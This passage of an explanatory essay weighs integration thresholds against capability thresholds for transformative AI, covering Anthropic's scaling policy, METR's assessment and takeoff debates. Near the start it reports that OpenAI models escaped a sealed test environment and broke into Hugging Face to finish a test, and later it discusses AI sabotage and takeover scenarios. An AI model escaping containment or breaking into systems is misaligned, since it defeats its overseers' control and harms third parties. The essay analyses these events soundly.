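# Is "complete integration" of AI with human institutions a meaningful threshold for transformative change?

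## What a threshold for AI-driven change is, and what "complete integration" could mean

Transformative AI is the usual name for artificial intelligence that brings about a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, as defined in *Transformative AI*, a reference page on the online forum LessWrong. Researchers, companies and governments try to forecast when such a change will come, so they need a rule for deciding when it has happened. Many proposed rules are based on what AI systems can do. Another would date the change from the point at which hospitals, firms, courts and ministries have finished rebuilding their work around AI. This threshold, "complete integration", is less familiar and harder to define.

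The lack of an agreed rule became a public issue in the summer of 2026. In an interview released by the podcast *Relentless* on 25 July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity." The singularity is an old name for the point at which machines surpass people and start to improve themselves, making progress too fast for anyone to predict or control. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that, days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models escaped a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, looking for material that would help them finish the test. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI and now Altman's rival, also declared that the singularity had arrived.

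The critics accepted that the break-in had happened but disputed its significance. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, that escaping control was only part of the test. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, whereas these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, on machines that OpenAI could still switch off. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), used the 1993 criteria of the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, which require machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence and improve itself repeatedly. They pointed out that the break-in taught the model nothing and left its internal parameters unchanged. Jon Crowcroft, a Cambridge professor of communications systems, told Live Science's *Elon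 Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* that the affair showed only a badly configured sandbox.

The psychologist Gary Marcus applies several criteria in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He observes that employers are rehiring people they had replaced, that the promised age of abundance has not come, that people can still shut the systems off, and that AI can do at most two of ten expert tasks he had once listed for a bet. He also complains that none of the executives has defined "Singularity". The complaint is fair, but his own tests could also conflict, since AI could do all ten tasks while employers went on rehiring people.

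Altman has something like a criterion, but it is loose. In Altman (2025), *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that the takeoff had started and that the singularity happens "bit by bit", with each wonder soon becoming routine. It is hard to see what evidence from any particular month could count against this. His dating has also changed. He placed humanity "past the event horizon" in June 2025, in the singularity in July 2026, and "on the eve of the singularity" on a podcast of 6 December 2026, which Sanders (2026) covers in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a clearer test in an October 2026 lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, printed in Clark (2026), *Import AI 477*. He said that the singularity "is here" because AI has begun to speed up science as a whole. His test concerns the pace of science and does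 not depend on whether a model sets its own goals or can edit its own weights.

### What a criterion does

A transition criterion is a rule for deciding when one state of the world has given way to another. A threshold is the value that satisfies the rule. Either can be flawed on its own, and *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas's 2023 review of the field's vocabulary for the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example of each. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to update the number six times within a decade. In the Outer Space Treaty, the rule itself tracked the wrong thing, so adjusting a number would not have helped. The treaty banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union then developed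 a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without, strictly speaking, putting them in orbit.

Forecasts of AI-driven change depend heavily on how the threshold is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. The median for the full automation of labour, which the reviewers take to require economic deployment as well as capability, was 2116, 69 years later. Rewording a question under the same definition can move the answer by another ten to fifteen years. A shared criterion would mean that forecasters were at least predicting the same event, but it would not end the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues also find that people with similar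 training, looking at the same data, reach very different conclusions even when the definitions are fixed.

A forecast can depend heavily on the criterion it uses. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) answers a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. The question's criterion was AI that could learn nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. The essay takes this to require that such systems exist and be deployed at scale by 2043. On that reading, robots able to do most human labour would not count if they cost too much to replace low-wage workers. A reader interested only in whether machines will be able to do the work by 2043 could accept much of the essay's reasoning and still give a far higher probability.

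### Four families of criterion

Most of the tests above belong to one of four families, which differ in where they tell the observer to look.

A capability threshold concerns what a system can do under stated test conditions, whether or not anyone uses it. *AGI*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes an early definition from 1997, which describes systems that rival the human brain and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Marcus's ten tasks are also a test of this kind, as is the requirement that a model improve itself.

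Integration criteria instead concern how AI is used inside institutions. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) distinguishes using AI, which means applying a tool in at least one function, from integrating it, which means embedding it in recurring workflows. For example, a tax office uses AI if its clerks sometimes consult a chatbot, but it has integrated AI into at least one process if every return goes through a model before a clerk sees it.

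An outcome criterion defines the threshold by AI's effects on the world, regardless of what causes them. The expert survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) set the threshold at AI that replaces people for at least half of economically useful work. Other versions are based on how fast output grows or whether the change is irreversible.

The dependence criterion is met when institutions can no longer function without AI, or when they no longer need people. Jackson's requirement that an AI sustain itself and Marcus's remark about the off switch both fall under this criterion.

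Maas collected 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and grouped them by whether they emphasise the form of the system (as in "human-level AI"), the technical pathway that leads to it, its effects on society, or the critical capabilities that make it dangerous. In the scheme used here, form and critical capabilities both fall mostly under capability, and effects on society correspond to outcomes. The pathway to a system has no bearing on when a transition has happened. Maas has no separate group for integration. The closest term is "general-purpose technology", which he places under societal effects. The literature therefore has far fewer terms for how deeply an institution has absorbed AI than for what AI might be or do.

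In his review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas also notes that the societal definitions may be usable only in retrospect, once the systems have spread through the economy. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, made a similar point to Live Science about the singularity, which he said must "change everything" and will be recognisable only in hindsight. This limitation matters little to historians, but regulators need a definition they can apply beforehand. Maas therefore argues that the right definition depends on whether one wants to build, study or regulate the technology.

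### The three parts of integration

Integration is easier to discuss in parts. An institution has equipment, people with assigned jobs, and records that it exchanges with others, and AI can enter any one of these without entering the rest. For example, a hospital might buy an AI system to read chest scans.

At first, a few radiologists upload difficult images to an AI system for a second opinion. They are using the system, but the department would carry on as before if the subscription lapsed.

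The organisational part starts when the hospital changes who does what. Suppose the model now reads every scan on arrival and sorts the queue, so that the radiologist begins with the most urgent case instead of the oldest. Managers then have to decide whether anyone still reads the scans the model marks as clear, who signs the report, and who is responsible for a missed tumour. They also have to work out how to train junior doctors, who learn on easy scans that may no longer reach them.

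On the technical side, the scanner has to send its images to the model automatically, and the result has to appear in the patient's record. Someone must check whether the model's error rate changes when the hospital replaces a scanner or the supplier updates the model. The hospital also needs a procedure for when the connection fails.

Information conventions are the shared formats, codes, identifiers and record-keeping rules that let separate parties use each other's information. Scanners from different makers already store images in a common format, DICOM, which is a large part of why one model can read them all. The model's findings also need a convention, one that specifies whether an entry is a diagnosis, a probability or a prompt to look again, and whether it names the version of the model that produced it. If the family doctor, the insurer and the cancer registry each interpret the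 entry differently, it isn't useful outside the hospital and a clerk has to type it in again. The hospital cannot fix this alone, because a convention requires other parties to agree.

The three parts can easily advance at different rates. A hospital might connect the model to every scanner but leave its radiologists working through the queue in the old order. Another might redesign every job in the department but still send its results out as scanned letters. Common adoption figures measure little of this. As *The Agentic Economy* notes, the consulting firm McKinsey counts organisations that use AI in at least one business function, so a hospital where only two radiologists use AI could be counted the same as one that has rebuilt its whole department.

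### What "complete" would mean

"Complete integration" has no agreed definition and is not an established technical term. This hospital might count as completely integrated when every chest scan passes through the model, when every department has made a similar change, or when the staff can no longer read scans without the model. A prudent hospital will avoid the last of these because it wants doctors who can work through an outage, so under that strict definition a well-run hospital would never be completely integrated. Defining the term for a whole society is harder, because someone must also decide which institutions are important enough to count.

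Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, cites a related idea, Ben Garfinkel's proposal of "near-complete automation" as the benchmark for AI having revolutionised society. This benchmark applies to tasks, which can be almost fully automated without complete integration. For example, a firm might automate nearly all its tasks and still keep its records in formats that no other firm can read.

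The nearest thing to a formal integration criterion is in Nogay (2026), *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)*. Hidir Selcuk Nogay, an electrical engineer, multiplies two scores that each run from 0 to 1. The autonomy index, AIx, averages four components: how many decisions the system makes without human override, how far it carries them out itself, how well it adapts in real time, and whether it can modify itself. The infrastructure coupling coefficient, ICC, is the product of three more: penetration of energy infrastructure, dependence of data infrastructure, and embedding in physical systems. AI then qualifies as the next general-purpose technology when

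AIx × ICC > τ

where τ is the threshold. Because ICC is a product, a weak component drags down the whole, and even three strong ones at 0.9 give only 0.73.

Nogay gives τ no value and says that it depends on macroeconomic and institutional conditions. His scores for four sectors are illustrative, not measured. Manufacturing scores 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64 and is labelled as having arrived, while smart power grids score 0.49 and are labelled as near. Taken at face value, those labels would put τ between 0.49 and 0.64, well below 1, so even this criterion does not require completion. Nogay also models autonomy as growing along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling set by regulation, ethics and safety rules. If that ceiling is below 1, full autonomy is never reached. The formula also lacks a direct measure of whether an organisation has redesigned its jobs or agreed on conventions with its neighbours.

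### A weak claim and a strong claim

People who say that integration matters may mean either of two things. The weak claim is that AI yields more in institutions that have rebuilt themselves around it. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, an August Axios report on the singularity talk, makes a version of this point. It says that even a rapid intelligence explosion inside the laboratories could take far longer to change daily life, because companies must redesign workflows and governments must develop expertise. Convergence Analysis likewise distinguishes when someone develops transformative AI from when it transforms society. The weak claim is about efficiency and delay, and is compatible with almost any view about thresholds.

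The strong claim is that the transition happens only when integration is complete, however capable the machines are before then. This assumes that completing integration changes something that partial integration did not. The weak claim does not support that assumption. If each hospital gains by rebuilding, the gains accumulate one hospital at a time, and the last to rebuild adds roughly as much as one in the middle. Information conventions are the most likely exception, because a shared format may be worth little until nearly everyone has adopted it.

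The strong claim also applies to only some kinds of transformative change. Convergence Analysis counts as transformative a scenario in which a malicious actor uses advanced AI to create a virus that kills nearly everyone. That would not require any institution to integrate AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* distinguishes a single exceptional feat by an AI from the performance of economically useful tasks in bulk. The strong claim is plausible, at most, for change that comes through bulk work.

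## The case for capability thresholds

A capability threshold lets regulators and developers act before a change arrives, which is usually what they want. A company can test a model for weeks before releasing it, but nobody can measure how far hospitals have reorganised around the model until after its release. People who favour capability thresholds also argue, more boldly, that sufficiently capable AI will do most of the integration work itself, and that a few such systems in one laboratory could change the world before most institutions have adopted them.

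### Thresholds that trigger action

AI companies already write capability thresholds into their safety policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on them.

Under a capability threshold, a company promises to apply certain protections if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. For models past that point, the company promises to maintain access controls, security measures and filters on dangerous requests. Integration is irrelevant to this threshold because one customer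 with bad intentions is enough to make the capability matter.

Other thresholds in the same policy depend partly on how AI is used. The list is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry covers AI systems that are "highly relied on" and have extensive access to sensitive assets, so that they could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. Whether a system meets this threshold depends partly on how deeply an institution has integrated AI. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where models might tamper with the training of their successors.

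A threshold's usefulness depends on the response attached to it. Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes this as a binary trigger, which the company replaced in February 2026 with more flexible responses. Anthropic's main reason was that a company pausing alone would hand the lead to less careful rivals. Williams and Freund report another reason, which is a bigger problem for advocates of thresholds. Because crossing a threshold would have had such serious consequences, the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one, and testing before release helps only if the testers are willing to announce the result.

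### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The threshold most relevant to transformative change concerns AI's contribution to AI research. A developer can meet it through a substitution test or an acceleration test. The current wording comes from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still the latest version listed when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

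The substitution test requires the models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

The acceleration test has three parts. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automating research or engineering, rather than adding staff or chips, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Third, the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

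"Double" here means two years' progress in one, and because progress compounds, that is a lot. In the policy's example, a year of normal progress brings three times the computing power and a threefold gain in the efficiency of algorithms:

3 × 3 = 9

Two such years in one would give 9 × 9 = 81, and not 18.

Doubling the productivity of researchers would fall well short of this, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Suppose computing power still grows only threefold a year. Better algorithms then have to supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three years' worth of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where experiments and labour matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the pace of discovery takes about nine times the labour:

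√9 = 3

Cotra first estimates four to nine times, then raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls this very uncertain, though Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. A company whose researchers work ten times as fast might therefore only just pass the acceleration test.

Anthropic took a long time to settle the wording of its threshold for AI research. It introduced the threshold in October 2024 and split it in two the following March, with one level for automating an entry-level researcher's job and another for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the entry-level threshold, but admitted that ruling out that level required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). Two weeks later it replaced both levels with a single threshold,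 a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April it clarified that this referred to capabilities and not to researchers' productivity. The July revision added that the threshold is not met if progress is steady or slowing, even if it would have been far slower without AI. In the list of changes, Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

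Some of that difficulty arises because the acceleration test measures a trend across several models inside a company that uses them heavily, which testing a single model cannot establish. The acceleration test is closer to an outcome criterion applied to one laboratory than to a capability threshold, and it loses some of the advantage of testing before release.

### METR's assessment and the announcement of November 2026

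*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an outside attempt to measure the acceleration. Between August and October 2026, METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

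The central estimate is about two, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, measured against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Lorica adds that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not generalise well to messier work.

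Readers cannot check the causal claim that the acceleration test depends on, which is that AI is responsible for most of the continuing speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, notes that the redactions cover the reasons for that claim.

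A companion document shows how narrow the margin was. In its August risk report, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of Anthropic's report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet". Cotra read the later assessment and concluded that Anthropic had crossed. The rule is now clear enough, but the uncertainty range is too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

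Anthropic then announced on 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share offering, that it had met the threshold. It said this judgment was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

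The word "expect" makes the threshold usable as a warning, because by the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic admitted in its filing of 2 November that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is harder to audit than a measurement, and the company has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

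If the threshold is met, Anthropic is committed to doing ambitious security research, keeping comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems search for threats, testing its models' behaviour systematically, and publishing reports with outside review. It is not automatically committed to stopping development, but it promises to delay development as needed if it has a clear lead over every competitor and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic also recommends stronger protections for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand attacks by the best-resourced states, but it cannot promise to follow these recommendations alone.

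So the threshold produced a public announcement and a list of duties before anyone had shown that the doubling had occurred. An integration criterion could not have done this, because in November 2026 there was nothing outside the laboratory to measure.

### AI that does its own integrating

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He observed that the chatbots of the time were hard to put to work without elaborate workarounds because, unlike employees, they could not use a computer, lacked knowledge of the company, and could not stay with a project for weeks. He expected that as developers removed these limitations, they would produce a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that joins a firm much as a new hire does, reads the same messages, uses the same software, and finishes long assignments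 alone.

Firms already know how to absorb a new colleague. If an AI can join in the same way, a firm needs few new systems, and integration gets easier as capability rises. Aschenbrenner concluded that businesses might still be working out how to use weaker systems when such a drop-in worker arrives, so the economic value of AI would jump instead of climbing steadily.

In the hospital example, a system that could do all of a radiologist's computer work would need no special connection to the scanner, because it could open the image in the existing viewer and type an ordinary report. If another institution used a different format, the AI could do the retyping that a clerk does now. This capability would largely solve the technical side of integration and partly solve the problem of conventions. It would do much less for the organisational side, because greater skill does not determine who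 is responsible for a missed tumour.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the argument further in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He thinks most people focus on how clever a single AI will be and overlook the consequences of its being software. A company could copy its best engineer, including the unwritten knowledge that makes her good, as many times as it could afford the computing power. Copies of one chief executive could follow every project in detail and share what they learned with one another. A firm made of AI could also duplicate itself entirely. Human companies cannot do this reliably, which is one reason an excellent company does not reproduce itself in every other market. Because AI firms could, competition would select among them much faster.

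If Patel is right, transformative change doesn't require existing institutions to finish integrating AI, because new ones will take their customers. A bank that still routes its loans through committees in 2040 would be about to close, so it would not be evidence that the transition was incomplete. Integration might well end up nearly complete among the surviving institutions, but as a result of the change rather than its cause.

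The argument is strongest for software companies and weakest for institutions that competitors are not free to replace. A start-up cannot outcompete a court or a tax office, and it cannot treat patients without a licence. Even an automated manufacturer would have to buy land, register its products and sell to customers who may still work in the old way. Patel's firms could transform a large part of the economy without changing the state much.

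Commentators also disagree about what slow adoption proves. In *Thoughts on AI progress* (December 2025), Patel dismissed talk of diffusion lags as an excuse for missing capabilities. He argued that employers already hire people with little idea of how good they will be, so they would quickly take on AI workers that were as good as people and could read the whole company archive in minutes. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that businesses have to reorganise before even a very capable technology pays. Patel's inference is reasonable, but if every delay counts as proof that the AI was not capable enough, no delay could ever show that integration matters. We can interpret the speed of adoption only after establishing how capable the systems are by other means, such as tests on real paid work.

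### Decisive change without wide adoption

Aschenbrenner and Patel both assume that AI transforms the world by doing a lot of work in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI may not need to do that much work. He developed his argument for a local intelligence explosion in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson and in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013).

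Human beings have improved their tools for thousands of years, but the brain that designs the tools has stayed much the same. An AI that can do AI research would break this pattern because it would also improve the designer. The process would sustain itself and grow if each improvement made possible more than one further improvement of the same size, as a nuclear chain reaction grows when each fission triggers more than one other. With less than one, it would gradually stop. Yudkowsky looks to evolution for evidence about which case applies. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and broadly similar in design, but humans can do far more, which suggests to him that returns to better cognition do not fall off quickly.

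The process could happen within one project because it needs little from the rest of the economy beyond the computers that project already has. A system far beyond human ability could then act on the world through narrow channels, such as an internet connection and laboratories that take orders by post. On this account, the integration of AI into institutions would be the wrong threshold to watch.

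Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, agrees that AI will eventually cause explosive change but expects plenty of advance notice. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. The mediocre version will already be very valuable, so many companies will build and use it, with visible effects on the economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. This is slow only in relative terms, since a four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the doubling time in 2019 at nineteen years.

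Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in a written exchange that the institute published in November 2021. Yudkowsky doubted that economic output would give much advance warning. He argued that regulation prevents large parts of the economy from using better technology, so AI could become very capable while growth figures hardly moved, until a system arrived that did not need permission. Christiano replied, in essence, that investors look hard for profits, so AI could leap from modest usefulness to world-changing power only if everyone had overlooked a series of lucrative steps in between.

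Yudkowsky's position depends on integration being slow. People who stress how long institutions take to absorb a technology usually conclude that society will have time to adjust. He accepts much of that premise but reaches the grimmer conclusion that the decisive capability will arrive before integration is complete. Slow adoption is therefore evidence against capability thresholds only if nothing decisive can happen inside a laboratory in the meantime.

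Christiano and Yudkowsky did put numbers on one disagreement, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about an 8% chance and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. This result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence, and it concerns the speed of progress in mathematics, not whether economic effects come before decisive ones.

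METR's findings are more relevant, although they support both sides. They suggest that AI is speeding up its own development inside one company, and Lorica reports that the assessors found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra argues that if the gains compound, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. This is roughly the feedback loop Yudkowsky described. However, as Christiano would expect, it has begun with a doubling that an outside team could detect while it was under way, and with systems that paying customers also use.

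The feedback loop also needed some integration, since Anthropic's researchers had to give their models real work, with access to code and experiments, before the models could accelerate anything. But integrating AI into one firm is very different from integrating it into a whole society, and an AI company is about the easiest place to start. If the feedback continues from there, when it becomes dangerous will not depend on whether hospitals and ministries have integrated AI.

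### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, separates two questions that people in this debate tend to conflate. The first, capabilities takeoff, is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and surpass human intelligence. The second, impact takeoff, is how quickly AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative.

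A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Regulation, safety concerns and other bottlenecks might hold back very advanced AI and then ease only gradually, over decades. Or, as Aschenbrenner argues, more advanced systems might be quicker to adopt, so that impact would accelerate faster than capability. In Davidson's extreme case, which resembles what Yudkowsky fears, regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost completely until a misaligned system suddenly takes power from humanity.

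He thinks impact is probably more important than capability but harder to forecast. He also warns that the change may not appear in economic statistics until long after dangerous capabilities exist. Physical limits can further widen the gap between capability and impact. In his growth model, unlimited cognitive labour raises output only about fourfold if machinery, buildings and technology stay fixed.

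To measure capability, Davidson asks what share of cognitive tasks AI can perform. He weights each task by the money people earned doing it in 2020:

weight of a task = earnings from that task ÷ all earnings

His main measure of takeoff speed is the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of these tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Automating a task also requires enough computing power to replace everyone who does it, so a highly capable system that is too expensive to copy would not count.

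The word "readily" matters most for the comparison with integration. AI can readily perform a task only if it is profitable to do the engineering and adjust the workflow so that it can perform the task in practice, and if organisations could finish those adjustments within one year if they made them a priority. Davidson excludes tasks that AI could do in principle, but only after people had done a lot of work restructuring workflows and preparing suitable inputs.

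A capability definition therefore includes an assumption about integration, so the threshold partly measures the condition of institutions. Two countries could have the same AI. In one, hospitals share a format for test results and could connect the model in six months. In the other, hospitals, insurers and registries would first need three years to agree on a format. By Davidson's definition, AI can readily do the work in the first country but not in the second.

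This does not concede the case for complete integration. The definition limits the rebuilding that the technology may require to what organisations could do within a year if they tried, and it would be satisfied even if none of them did. But it does undermine the idea that capability is a property of the machine alone, which an observer could measure with a test and then compare with the slow process of adoption. Anyone who claims that AI "can do" a job has to decide how much help from the workplace to allow.

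### Is the level arbitrary?

The one-year limit could as easily have been two years, which would bring the date forward. Anthropic's policy similarly relies on a factor of two, a factor of five and three generations of models. Nobody has shown that anything special happens when progress reaches exactly twice its old rate, or that slightly slower progress is safe. If critics object that the end point of "complete integration" has no independent justification, its defenders can make the same objection to these numbers.

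The usual reply is that a threshold for action need only be early enough. A town by a river might start its evacuation when the water reaches four metres, because the evacuation takes six hours and the river, even at its fastest, takes longer than that to rise from four metres to the first houses. The river does not change in kind at that height. The exact figure is a matter of convenience, but the time needed to evacuate justifies a figure near four metres rather than one metre or eight.

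For AI, the same reasoning requires estimating how long the response will take and how long the remaining rise in capability will take. The second is harder to estimate because rising capability changes the speed of further progress. If that speed doubles, a gap that would have taken two years to close takes one, or less if progress keeps accelerating. A threshold that once left enough time to respond may therefore leave too little by the time a company reaches it. Anthropic acknowledges that it might make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses. That seems right, and it would also help with the incentive problem, since a company has less reason to deny crossing a threshold when the first response is undemanding.

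However, a capability threshold that is early enough to be useful to a regulator usually comes before the transformation, so a historian or forecaster who wants to date the transformation will need another criterion. The exception is Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the existence of a sufficiently capable system practically settles the outcome. In that case, the warning and the transformation could be so close together that neither the distinction between them nor a threshold set at that level would matter.

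## The case for integration: organisations must be rebuilt before a technology pays

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, think that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades, because a technology pays only as people build products from it, learn to use them and reorganise their work. They set out this argument in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and applied it to AGI in *AGI is not a milestone*. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that they expect this slow pace even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. It also compares AI to electricity, since by "normal" they do not mean minor.

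### From invention to adaptation

Narayanan divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages, each with its own measure and its own source of delay.

| Stage | What happens | How to measure it | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods and models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn models into products | Studies of how much a product helps its users | Capable models are still unreliable |
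| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | Surveys | People need time to learn, and safety is a concern |
| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Economic indicators | Many parties have to change together |

Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship reviews, illustrates the scheme with law firms. A new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion means getting many law firms to use the tool. Diffusion covers the last two stages in the table, adoption and adaptation. A lawyer who tries the tool has adopted it, but her firm adapts only when it stops billing by the hour for research that now takes minutes. Narayanan remarks that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, and a model's passing the exam belongs to the first stage.

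Adaptation is the least predictable stage because it often requires collective action. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology. Better technology exists and everyone can see the harm of not modernising, but the institutions have not managed to switch.

### Capability, power and the state of the world

In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such systems would matter enormously. But they argue that outperforming people at most work is a property of the world rather than of an AI system, because it depends on how far people have chosen to build AI into their institutions. Testing for it in a laboratory would therefore be a category error. For example, an AI cannot do the whole job of a medical researcher unless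 society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not and will not do.

The example is weaker than it looks. Ethics committees restrict human researchers too, and an AI could design a trial and analyse the results while a person obtained the approvals. Permission would then limit part of the job, and the rest would depend on the AI's capability. The general point still holds for any job whose output depends on what others allow.

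Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and reject them all:

- Definitions based on impact, such as OpenAI's, give no advance notice. Until AI has spread everywhere, nobody can be sure that it is able to automate real work.
- Definitions based on internals ask whether a system understands causes, plans and learns as people do. Researchers cannot easily observe this, and engineers keep building systems that pass substitute tests, such as the Turing test, without the qualities the tests were meant to detect. AI is also so uneven that it may transform the economy long before it resembles a person in every respect.
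- Definitions based on behaviour in controlled settings usually come down to benchmark scores. Developers then optimise for the benchmarks, and can beat them with systems that are not much use outside.

Narayanan and Kapoor object that impact definitions can only be applied afterwards, and a criterion of complete integration would have the same fault. They do not propose one. They think AGI is not a milestone at all, and nothing in a gradual process of diffusion makes the moment when the last institution adapts special. But they do not dismiss capability. In their guide, they describe a plan to detect when AI agents cross the thresholds for transformative effects in particular fields, and call these thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient". They therefore disagree with advocates of capability thresholds mostly about how soon the effects follow.

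The argument also concerns danger. It distinguishes capability, the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, the ability to modify the environment. Proving a theorem takes capability, whereas ordering materials or directing experiments takes power, which people can withhold. The distinction is useful, but a sufficiently capable system can acquire some power that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's models did in the break-in of July 2026.

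Narayanan and Kapoor concede that self-improving AI could cause some sudden effects even if wider diffusion stayed slow, and they favour early warning systems for it. In September 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to achieving it. METR's assessment of Anthropic makes that judgement look dated, but the two say their economic argument does not depend on that judgement.

### Why speeding up one step is not enough

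Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim. Staff spend six of those days reading documents and writing assessments. For the other four, the file waits for a manager's signature and the weekly payment run. AI then makes the reading and writing ten times faster and leaves the rest alone:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6/10) = 1 ÷ 0.46 ≈ 2.2

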